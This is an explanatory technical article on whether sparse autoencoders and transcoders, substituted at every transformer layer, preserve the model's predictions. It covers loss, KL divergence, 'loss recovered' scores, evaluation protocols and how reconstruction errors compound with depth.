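# Can Sparse Features, Put in Place of Every Layer, Reproduce a Transformer's Computation?

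## What are sparse features, and what does it mean to replace a layer with them?

A sparse feature is a direction in a neural network's internal activation space, paired with a unit whose output measures how active that direction is on a given piece of text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, learn thousands or millions of these features. They use them to rewrite a vector of several thousand unlabelled numbers as a short list of active features, many of which a person can name. To replace a layer, a researcher substitutes this rewritten version for the original vector and runs the rest of the network on it. If the network still predicts text about as well as before, the features have preserved most of what the rest of the network uses from that layer.

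### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next.

Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. It starts as a stored vector for the token and passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Both read the stream and add their output to it. Leaving normalization aside for a moment, one layer computes

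$$r' = r + \mathrm{Attn}(r), \qquad r'' = r' + \mathrm{MLP}(r').$$

*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) points out that a large share of the residual stream at any layer comes from earlier layers, unchanged or lightly transformed, because each part of the transformer only adds to the stream.

Only attention moves information between positions. An attention block has several heads. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, called the attention pattern, and uses them to take a weighted sum of vectors from those positions. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons.

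Before either part reads the stream, a normalization step divides the vector by a measure of its overall size. This keeps the scale steady, but a change along one direction then slightly rescales everything else the part reads. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

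A neural network would be easier to interpret if every neuron represented one thing. Some neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 do, responding to curves and little else. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observed that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Most neurons in these models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so the texts that activate one of them have no common theme.

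The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Because the directions overlap, a readout for one property picks up a faint false signal when a property with an overlapping direction is present. This interference stays low if the properties are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping properties then seldom occur together.

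*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two independent properties, each equal to 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, are stored in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. The first is read out as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Both readouts are exact unless the two properties occur at once, in which case they cancel and both readouts are 0. At *p* = 0.01 this method accounts for about 99 percent of the variance of each property, while the best linear readout accounts for 50 percent, however small *p* is.

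Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn such arrangements through training. They trained small networks to represent five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were common, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and the team said it was very unclear which results would generalize to real networks.

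Polysemantic neurons in a real network do not prove that it uses superposition. Shi and colleagues note that if two properties have perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both properties, even though the directions are still perpendicular. The assumption that each property has one direction may also be too simple. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent findings of meaningful properties whose geometry is more complicated than a single line.

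### The sparse autoencoder

If a network stores its properties as overlapping directions, a method that looks for directions has a better chance than one that looks at neurons. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard method of this kind. It is a small network with one hidden layer, which researchers train separately on activations they have collected from the model. For an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries it computes

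$$f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns $x$ into $M$ feature activations, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and the decoder adds up the matching columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, each multiplied by its activation. Those columns are the learned directions, and the full set of features is the dictionary. Training minimizes

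$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f),$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, $S$ is a penalty on activity, and $\lambda$ sets how much error the training will accept for a shorter list of active features.

The function $\sigma$ decides which features count as active. ReLU zeroes negative values and passes the rest, so it needs a penalty on the sum of the activations to make them sparse. TopK keeps the *k* largest values and zeroes all others, and needs no penalty. JumpReLU zeroes any value below a threshold learned for that feature and passes larger values unchanged, with a penalty on the number of active features. Penalizing the sum of activations pushes every active value towards zero, including the correct ones, which is one reason *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) prefers TopK. *Gemma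 Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, which reconstructs slightly better at a given sparsity and lets the number of active features vary from token to token.

As a toy example, let the activation be $x = (3.0,\ 1.0,\ 1.2,\ 0.8)$ and let the dictionary hold six features in these four dimensions. To keep the arithmetic short, each encoder row equals its feature's direction, every encoder bias is −1, and the decoder bias is zero.

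| Feature | Direction | Overlap with $x$ | After the bias | After TopK, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Features 1 and 5 are active, each at 2.0, and the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = 2\,(1,0,0,0) + 2\,(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12) = (3,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1).$$

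Feature 2 overlaps with $x$ by 1.0 only because its direction overlaps with that of feature 5. The bias removes this interference by subtracting 1, which brings feature 2's activation to 0.

With two active features, the reconstruction error is $x - \hat{x} = (0,\ 0,\ 0.2,\ -0.2)$. Its squared length is 0.08, less than 1 percent of the squared length of $x$, which is 12.08. Plain ReLU would also have kept feature 3, at 0.2, which would have halved the squared error but made a third feature active.

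An error of less than 1 percent may be harmless, but even an error this small in length can remove everything along the one direction that a later component uses. Suppose that a neuron in the next layer computes the third coordinate minus the fourth. It receives 0.4 from the original activation but 0 from the reconstruction. The training loss above has no term that measures this effect.

Real dictionaries are much larger. Lieberum and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained more than 400 SAEs on the Gemma 2 language models, most with between 16,000 and 131,000 features and a few with a million. The whole suite took over 20 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained a single SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Of these features, 7 percent were dead, meaning they had stopped activating altogether. Without countermeasures, as many as 90 percent were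 dead in their tests. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary in advance, so these figures don't measure how many properties a model represents. For the same reason, some authors, including Lieberum and colleagues, call the learned units "latents" and reserve "feature" for whatever the model itself represents.

Researchers often describe SAE features as monosemantic, that is, as having one meaning across the contexts in which they are active, whereas a typical neuron has several. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, tested a version of this claim automatically. They showed a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 text snippets that activate a feature and had it write an explanation. Using only that explanation, the same model then judged whether the feature was active in each of 100 snippets, 50 that activate it and 50 that do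 not. For SAEs on the MLP outputs of four small models, the average score was between 67 and 80 percent, compared with about 50 for guessing, so the explanations were informative but often led to wrong judgments.

Even if a perfect score showed that every feature had one clear meaning, later layers might not use those features, and the dictionary might not cover everything in the activation. There is also some reason to doubt the scores. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several such tests.

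### Where the features go in

An SAE can reconstruct activations at any of three points in each layer: the residual stream after the MLP adds its output, the MLP's output before that addition, or the output of the attention heads. The choice determines how much of the information passing through the network the reconstruction replaces.

At any point in the model, the residual stream holds the token's starting vector plus the output of every attention block and MLP so far. Later layers have no other source for this information, so when sparse features replace the stream, those layers lose whatever the features miss.

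Replacing an MLP's output with an SAE's reconstruction limits the damage, because it changes only what that MLP adds to the residual stream and leaves the rest of the stream untouched. The same holds for attention, where the SAE reconstructs the outputs of all heads, joined into one vector, before the linear map that carries them into the stream. The heads still compute their own attention patterns, and the features replace only their outputs. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found interpretable features here too, including some for long-range context and some for induction, the continuation of a pattern from earlier in the text. Whole heads are no easier to interpret than neurons. The same team examined every head in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90 percent have several unrelated roles.

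In the middle layers of Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs at all three sites missed a roughly comparable fraction of the variance in their activations, but splicing in the residual-stream SAEs consistently raised the model's prediction loss more than splicing in the others. They conjecture that a single MLP or attention block contributes only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in its output is small relative to the whole stream. Suppose an MLP's output is a tenth as long as the stream. An error a fifth as long as that output changes the stream by 2 percent of its length, while an error a fifth as long as the stream changes it by 20 percent. A small increase in loss from replacing an MLP's output is therefore weaker evidence of a good dictionary than the same increase on the residual stream, because even a fairly bad dictionary for the MLP's output might raise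 the loss only slightly.

### Describing a state and imitating a computation

Even a perfect SAE can't explain how a network turns one state into the next. An SAE on an MLP's output only re-describes the result after the MLP's original neurons have computed it. If we put a perfect SAE at every site in the network, we could read every state, but the same unreadable neurons would still compute each state from the one before.

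A per-layer transcoder (PLT) aims at the steps. It has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's *input* $x$ and training fits it to the MLP's *output*:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f).$$

With a PLT in place, the MLP no longer runs. A few dozen active features approximate the output that thousands of neurons used to compute.

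The gain is that connections between features become easy to calculate. Take feature *i* in one layer and feature *j* in a later one, both active. The direct contribution of *i* to the input of *j* is

$$f_i \cdot \langle d_i, e_j \rangle,$$

the activation of *i* times the overlap between its decoder direction $d_i$ and the encoder row $e_j$ of the later feature. The overlap depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. With SAEs the corresponding path runs through the MLP's own nonlinear neurons, and both factors change with the input. Shi and colleagues attach two conditions to the formula: it treats the attention patterns as constants, and it describes the original network only to the extent that the transcoder is a good approximation of the MLP.

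That approximation is harder than copying a vector. One reason is that, for any fixed set of active features, a transcoder is a linear map of low rank, because it can write only along those few features' directions. The MLP it approximates behaves on each region of its input like a linear map of relatively high rank. Paulo and colleagues, who explain this mismatch, therefore added a direct linear path from input to output and called the result a skip transcoder. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs at all three sites and skip transcoders on every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

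Once every layer has a dictionary, the next step is to put them all in at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) calls the result a replacement model. In that paper's model, features replace every MLP, while attention runs as before. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a variant whose features can write to the MLP outputs of several layers.

Good results on single layers do not guarantee that a model with every layer replaced will work. Each encoder learned its features from the activations of the original network. In a replacement model, the encoder at layer 10 receives a stream that the replacements below it have altered, so it may get inputs unlike any in its training data. Ameisen and colleagues warn that reconstruction errors can compound from layer to layer.

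The question is whether good dictionaries for every layer, taken together, can stand in for the network. Shi and colleagues distinguish two senses of this in their scale of claims about features. Functional substitution requires that the model behave as before when reconstructions replace its activations. Mechanistic faithfulness also requires that the account in terms of features predict how changes it was not fitted to will affect the network's internals and output. A replacement model could meet the first standard and still reach its answers by a different route from the original.

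## How is the damage from replacing one layer, or all of them, measured?

Researchers test for functional substitution, the weaker of these two standards, by running the same text through the original model and through the model with reconstructions in place. Each run gives a probability distribution over the next token at every position. Researchers measure the gap between the two distributions in several ways, which can rank the same two replacements differently.

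### Loss, divergence and agreement

Cross-entropy loss is the quantity that language models minimize in training. At each position it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss on a text is the average over all positions. The unit is the nat. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.05 costs 3.0. If $\mathrm{CE}(S)$ is the loss with reconstructions at a set of layers $S$, and $\mathrm{CE}(\emptyset)$ is the loss of the original model, the loss increase is

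$$\Delta_S = \mathrm{CE}(S) - \mathrm{CE}(\emptyset).$$

An increase of 0.16 nats means the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by about 15 percent, because $e^{-0.16} \approx 0.85$.

The loss increase depends only on the token that came next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence covers the whole vocabulary. With $P$ for the original model's distribution and $Q$ for the altered model's, it is

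$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

again averaged over positions. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the altered model gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the first token comes next. The loss increase is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.22 nats.

Both measures average the same quantity, $\ln(P/Q)$. The loss increase averages it over the tokens that occurred, and KL averages it over all possible next tokens, weighted by the original model's probabilities. The two would be equal on average if those probabilities matched the true frequencies of the text. Since no model matches them exactly, a replacement can in principle lower the loss by correcting one of the original's mistakes, and that correction counts as damage under KL. KL is therefore the better measure when the goal is to explain the original model, including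 its mistakes.

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both models give the highest probability to the same token. Ameisen and colleagues report about 50 percent for their replacement model. The measure is easy to understand but coarse. If two tokens with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 swap probabilities, the position counts as a disagreement, although the KL divergence is below 0.001 nats. A position still counts as an agreement if the top token falls from 0.99 to 0.51 and one other token gets the rest, even though the KL divergence is then 0.62 nats.

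The reconstruction error takes less compute than any of these measures, because it does not require running the rest of the model. It is a fair guide to them in some comparisons. When Gao and colleagues enlarged their dictionaries and held the number of active features fixed, the squared error closely predicted both KL and loss increase. The relation did not hold in other cases, such as when they changed the number of active features after training.

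Reconstruction error and KL can also rank methods differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons of each MLP in Gemma 3 4B and passed the result through a trained linear map. These neurons beat transcoders on KL but did clearly worse on reconstruction error. The map was trained partly on KL, which probably helped the neurons on that measure. Even so, ranking by reconstruction error alone would have favored transcoders, the wrong choice for anyone who cares about the model's predictions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses squared error as its only measure of completeness in the main results. It checks the resulting ranking against explained variance and cosine similarity, but those also measure reconstruction, so the check could not have revealed a disagreement with KL.

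A dictionary can also score perfectly on all of these measures without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation with a single active feature, by having one direction for each possible activation. A loss increase is therefore hard to judge without knowing the dictionary's size and its L0, the average number of features active on a token.

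### Why "loss recovered" flatters

Many papers convert the loss increase into a percentage. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, define loss recovered as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the original model's loss, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is the loss after zero ablation, which puts a vector of zeros in place of the activation. A score of 1 means that the loss has not changed, and 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than zeros. As *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes, a reconstruction that does worse than zeros gets a negative score.

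If the original loss is 2 nats and zero ablation raises it to 10, the increase is 8 nats. An SAE that recovers 98 percent of that increase still leaves the loss 0.16 nats above the original, and one that recovers 95 percent leaves it 0.4 nats above.

The denominator is this large because setting the residual stream to zero at every position removes everything the earlier layers computed about the text, so the remaining layers make the same prediction whatever the text was. For comparison, guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. A dictionary that preserved little more than the identity of the current token would give a much lower loss than zeros. Gao and colleagues raise this objection to the measure. Their own GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2 percent, yet the remaining damage was severe, as the next part explains.

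Percentages from different sites are not comparable either, because zeroing a single MLP's output usually raises the loss far less than zeroing the residual stream. If zeroing the MLP's output raises the loss by 0.2 nats, a replacement that raises it by 0.16 nats scores 20 percent. The same 0.16-nat increase scored 98 percent on the residual stream in the example above.

Dividing by the effect of zero ablation causes the same problem with KL divergence. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) defines its KL score as 1 minus the ratio of the SAE's KL divergence to that of zero ablation, so a very damaging ablation pushes every score towards 1.

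These scores may also be too noisy to separate similar dictionaries. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared variants of one SAE design across random seeds. Differences between the variants accounted for 16 percent of the variation in the cross-entropy score and 12 percent in the KL score, compared with 39 percent for squared error. The paper classes the cross-entropy and KL scores as weak evidence, although the KL score ranked the variants fairly consistently across seeds.

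### From nats to model quality

A loss increase is easier to judge when compared with a weaker model that has the same loss. In a 2024 online discussion, a researcher said SAEs for GPT-2 Small reconstructed well because inserting one raised the model's loss from about 3.3 nats to at most 3.6. A commenter replied, from memory, that 0.3 nats on the Pile, a large collection of training text, is roughly the gap between Pythia 410M and Pythia 2.8B. Both models belong to one open family, and the larger has nearly seven times as many parameters. The researcher thought this was probably about right, but warned that the GPT-2 and Pythia losses came from different texts and tokenizers.

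Gao and colleagues measured the damage in terms of training compute. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from the dictionary that scored 98.2 percent, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Both comparisons are dated, since they concern old models and early dictionaries, but *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still cites the 10 percent figure to show how much damage an SAE does. More recent work on scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the compute used to train it, helps show how reliably loss can be converted into compute.

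*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), a study of repeated training data, inverts a scaling law to turn a loss into an amount of compute. Suppose that loss falls with compute $C$ as $L = E + K C^{-\gamma}$, where $E$ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. A model whose loss rises from $L$ to $L + \Delta$ then matches one trained with a fraction

$$\left(\frac{L - E}{L - E + \Delta}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

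of the original compute. With $\gamma = 0.15$ and a loss 1 nat above the floor, an increase of 0.16 nats leaves 37 percent of the compute. If the model is only 0.5 nats above the floor, the same increase leaves 16 percent. These values are only illustrative, but they show that a given number of nats costs a stronger model more. In the study itself, a loss 2 to 4 percent higher was equivalent to losing about 19 to 33 percent of the compute.

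The result depends heavily on $E$, which is hard to estimate. The 2026 study fitted its curve to six points, which it warns is barely enough to fix three parameters. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) fits a separate floor for each test set, so the same loss increase can convert to different amounts of compute on different texts. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that loss falls more slowly than the law predicts at very large scales. For the largest current models, a conversion into compute gives an order of magnitude at best, and the raw increase in nats should always accompany it.

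### Three ways to replace several layers

When more than one layer is replaced, the measured damage also depends on what each encoder receives as input. For example, suppose a network has three layers, $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$, which turn the starting stream $r_0$ into $r_1$, then $r_2$, then $r_3$. The model computes its prediction from $r_3$. Each layer is followed by its own SAE ($S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$), which encodes the stream and decodes it again.

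Under the single-layer protocol, the researcher makes three separate runs. In the first, the researcher replaces $r_1$ with $S_1(r_1)$ and runs the original layers 2 and 3 on the result. The second run replaces only $r_2$, and the third only $r_3$. Each run gives the loss increase for one dictionary, which measures how much that dictionary discards of the information the rest of the original network uses.

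The clean-input protocol, also called teacher-forced, first runs the unmodified model and stores $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. In a second run, the researcher writes $S_1(r_1)$ into the stream after layer 1, $S_2(r_2)$ after layer 2 and $S_3(r_3)$ after layer 3. This is meant to measure the combined harm from the reconstruction errors when every encoder receives the kind of input it was trained on.

The error-propagating protocol, also called sequential-online, needs only one run. Layer 1 produces $r_1$, and $S_1(r_1)$ replaces it. Layer 2 computes its output from this reconstruction, $S_2$ replaces that altered output with its own reconstruction, and the process repeats through the remaining layers. This tests whether the dictionaries work when they are all in place at once, without access to the original model's activations, as they must when a replacement model runs on its own.

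| Protocol | Stream after layer 3 |
|---|---|
| Single-layer (three runs) | $F_3(F_2(S_1(r_1)))$; $F_3(S_2(r_2))$; $S_3(r_3)$ |
| Clean-input | $S_3(r_3)$ |
| Error-propagating | $S_3(F_3(S_2(F_2(S_1(r_1)))))$ |

The measured damage can depend more on the protocol than on the dictionary. Poduval and colleagues used residualized SAEs, which learn only the part of a layer's stream that an earlier layer does not predict, to replace the stream at four to seven layers of Gemma-2-9B. The loss rose by 0.03 to 0.06 nats with clean inputs and by 0.74 to 1.09 nats when errors could propagate.

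To compare joint replacement with the separate replacements, the same team defines overinteraction as

$$\mathrm{OI}(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta_{\{\ell\}},$$

the loss increase from replacing several layers together minus the sum of the increases from replacing each one alone. If three layers cost 0.05 nats each on their own and 0.40 nats together, the overinteraction is 0.25. Zero means that the separate losses add up exactly.

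Scoring dictionaries one at a time cannot show how their errors interact, even when two are designed to work as a pair. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) train one SAE on an MLP's input together with another on its output, so that each output feature depends on few input features. When they plot loss against the sparsity of this dependence, they average the two SAEs' separate loss scores, which does not show how well the model would predict with both in place.

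### When the last write erases the others

When ordinary SAEs overwrite the whole residual stream at every position, the joint loss under clean inputs is exactly the single-layer loss of the last dictionary, so it misses any error from the earlier ones. The table shows why. The first two reconstructions enter the stream and the layers after them compute with the altered values, but the third write replaces the result with $S_3(r_3)$, which does not depend on $S_1$ or $S_2$. This is a deduction from the set-up, not an experimental finding.

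Suppose the three dictionaries increase the loss by 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 nats on their own. The joint clean-input loss increase is 0.10 nats, whatever the first two dictionaries do, because the third write erases theirs. The overinteraction is therefore 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.50 nats, which a researcher could easily mistake for evidence that the errors cancel.

Poduval and colleagues report a clean-input loss for ordinary SAEs at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B. If their code writes reconstructions at every position, only the layer 18 SAE can affect that loss. Their residualized SAEs don't have this problem, because each reconstruction includes a prediction from the previous one, which carries errors from earlier SAEs through to the last reconstruction. The paper's overinteraction figures come from the error-propagating protocol, where each encoder reads what the earlier replacements produced,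 so the earlier SAEs still affect the result.

Replacing MLP outputs avoids the collapse as well, because each write only adds to the stream. If $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are the reconstruction errors of the three MLP outputs under clean inputs, the final stream is

$$r_3 - e_1 - e_2 - e_3 + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the outputs of the attention blocks. All three errors reach the end. The $\delta$ is there because only the encoders receive clean inputs, while the attention blocks in layers 2 and 3 read a stream that already contains the earlier errors. For MLP outputs, the clean-input protocol is therefore a real test of joint damage. A researcher can subtract its loss increase from the error-propagating one to estimate how much unfamiliar encoder inputs add.

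### The choice of test text

Most loss figures are averages over general web text. *SAEBench*, for example, uses 128-token passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and leaves out special tokens such as the marker that opens a text. These averages don't show how the damage is spread across tokens. An average increase of 0.1 nats may mean that loss rises by 0.1 at every token, or by 10 at one token in a hundred and not at all elsewhere.

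Some tests use only tokens that the original model predicts well. Shabalin and Piotrowski used 30 short passages to score graphs of how features influence one another. In each passage, the token to be predicted is rare and the original model gets it right. Selecting tokens this way tends to raise top-1 agreement, because a confident prediction can lose much of its probability and still rank first. For example, a fall from 0.95 to 0.70 adds 0.31 nats of loss without changing the top token. The loss increase also tends to be larger than on a random sample of equally confident predictions, because the selection leaves out the original model's mistakes, where changing the model's computation might have lowered the loss.

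A narrow task can make a poor dictionary look good. If every prompt asks the model to choose between two names, the reconstruction has to preserve little more than the difference between two scores. With only one prompt, a dictionary could reproduce the activation at each position perfectly by storing it as one feature, but this would explain nothing about any other prompt. A narrow task can also be unusually hard if it depends on a direction the dictionary lacks.

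The length of the test text matters because SAEs are trained on passages of a fixed length, which was only 64 tokens for Gao and colleagues. In 2024, researchers tested GPT-2 Small SAEs trained on 128-token passages. The reconstruction error and the loss increase were normal up to position 128 but rose steeply beyond it, most of all in the early layers.

The same tests included two sets of questions with known answers. On short passages with a missing last word, replacing the stream at a late layer did the most harm. On excerpts from children's books, each with twenty sentences of context, replacing it at an early layer cut accuracy from 42 percent to almost zero, while replacing it at a late layer left about two thirds of the original accuracy.

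## Do the losses from separate layers add up, and why?

An error at one layer changes the input to every later layer. It may grow or shrink before it reaches the output, and errors from other layers may reinforce or cancel it. In the 2024 discussion of GPT-2 Small SAEs, the commenter who compared a 0.3-nat increase with the gap between two Pythia models also asked what would happen if all the SAEs were inserted at once. The commenter expected the losses to add up, possibly faster than linearly, unless every SAE missed roughly the same part of the activations. The researcher replied that they had not yet tried inserting more than one at a time.

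Fairly simple mathematics shows when each outcome should occur. The few later measurements fit the commenter's exception better than the expectation, at least for ordinary SAEs on the residual stream.

### How an error grows or shrinks with depth

Take the error-propagating protocol, with an SAE after every layer. Let $r_\ell$ be the original stream after layer $\ell$, let $\tilde r_\ell$ be the altered stream at the same point, and let $e_\ell = r_\ell - \tilde r_\ell$ be the total error so far. The next layer computes its output from the altered stream. If the error is small, the layer responds to it almost linearly:

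$$F_{\ell+1}(r_\ell - e_\ell) \approx r_{\ell+1} - J_\ell\, e_\ell.$$

Here $J_\ell$ is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how its output changes when its input changes slightly. The SAE then replaces this output with a reconstruction, which misses a further amount $\epsilon_{\ell+1}$, the fresh error. The total is now

$$e_{\ell+1} = J_\ell\, e_\ell + \epsilon_{\ell+1}.$$

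Because each layer adds its output to the stream, $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix plus a term for the response of the attention block and the MLP. An error passes through unchanged unless those two parts respond to it. Their response can strengthen the error or partly cancel it, and attention can copy it to later positions. The stream vector also tends to get longer with depth, as it did in the GPT-2 Small tests, and normalization divides it by its length before each part uses it. An error of constant length therefore matters less in later layers.

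To get a sense of the numbers, suppose that each layer multiplies the length of an incoming error by the same gain $g$, and that every SAE adds a fresh error of variance $\sigma^2$, uncorrelated with the rest. Variances of uncorrelated errors add, so after 12 layers the variance of the total error is

$$V_{12} = \sigma^2\,(1 + g^2 + g^4 + \dots + g^{22}).$$

If the errors all point in the same direction when they combine, their lengths add instead, and the total squared error is $\sigma^2(1 + g + \dots + g^{11})^2$.

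| Gain per layer | Uncorrelated errors | Fully aligned errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.8 | 51 |
| 1.0 | 12 | 144 |
| 1.1 | 42 | 457 |

*Variance of the final error after 12 layers, as a multiple of one layer's fresh error.*

Raising the gain from 0.9 to 1.1 makes the final variance almost nine times as large. It also changes how much each dictionary matters. With uncorrelated errors, the first SAE's share of the final variance rises from 2 percent to 19 percent.

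However, error growth alone does not make the damage from replacing all the layers together exceed the sum of the damages from replacing each one separately. With a gain of 1.1, inserting each of the 12 SAEs separately and adding up the variances of their errors at the output again gives 42. Amplification raises this sum by as much as it raises the joint damage, so in this simple model the two can differ only if the errors are correlated.

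Research on pruning, which removes weights from a network to reduce the compute it needs, describes a similar build-up of error. *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (2025) calls it "reconstruction error explosion" and proves that a larger error at one layer raises the lower bound on the error at the next. The theorem does not imply that pruning several layers together increases the loss by more than the sum of the increases from pruning each alone.

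*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) comes close to measuring the gain in a real model. It inserts one pretrained SAE at a time into Llama-3-8B, at eight depths between layer 4 and layer 30, and tracks the KL divergence between the original and altered runs as the error moves through the later layers. With the SAE at layer 4 or 8, the divergence rose steeply within one or two layers and ended above 11 bits, or about 7.6 nats. With the SAE at layer 24, 28 or 30, it started low and stayed flat or grew slightly. The late SAEs thus introduced a smaller initial error, which was also amplified less afterwards. In GPT-2 Small, the paper's overall scores barely changed with depth, so strong amplification in early layers is not a general property of transformers.

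### When two errors cost more than their sum

The next step is from the error in the final stream to the damage in the predictions. An error $e$ in that stream shifts the score of every vocabulary token. If $\delta$ is the vector of shifts and $P$ is the original model's distribution, then for small shifts

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}_P(\delta) = \tfrac12\, e^{\top} H e.$$

The variance is taken over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability under the original model. $H$ is a symmetric matrix that depends on the original model's predictions and on how that model turns the stream into scores. There is no term proportional to $e$ because the KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when there is no error. Doubling a small error therefore quadruples the KL divergence.

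If two errors $a$ and $b$ reach the final stream together, expanding the square gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(a + b) \approx D_{\mathrm{KL}}(a) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b) + a^{\top} H b.$$

The last term determines whether the joint damage exceeds the sum. It is positive when both errors push the same tokens' scores in the same direction, and negative when they push in opposite directions. For unrelated errors, it averages about zero over many tokens.

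Suppose the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and one error raises the first token's score by 0.2 relative to the second. The KL divergence is 0.005 nats. If a second error does the same, the total shift is 0.4 and the KL divergence is 0.020 nats, twice the sum of the separate values. If the second error lowers the score by 0.2 instead, the two errors cancel and the KL divergence is zero. With 12 fully aligned errors at a gain of 1.0, the joint KL divergence would be 12 times the sum.

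The loss increase also has a term proportional to the error, because the original model's own predictions are imperfect. If the layers respond linearly, this term adds up exactly across layers, so any amount by which the combined increase exceeds the sum of the separate ones comes from the same cross term as in KL.

### Where the small-error account fails

All of this assumes small errors, but residual-stream SAEs often make large ones. In the Llama experiment, the SAE at layer 4 alone raised the loss by 10.4 bits (7.2 nats), and the one at layer 8 alone raised it by 9.9 bits (6.8 nats). Adding these increases to the original loss of 5.3 bits would give 25.6 bits. Guessing uniformly over the whole vocabulary gives a loss of only 17.0 bits, and to do much worse, a model would have to give most of the correct tokens far less probability than a uniform guess does. With both SAEs in place, the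 loss would almost certainly be far below 25.6 bits, whatever the directions of the two errors, because the first SAE already does most of the damage that the second could do.

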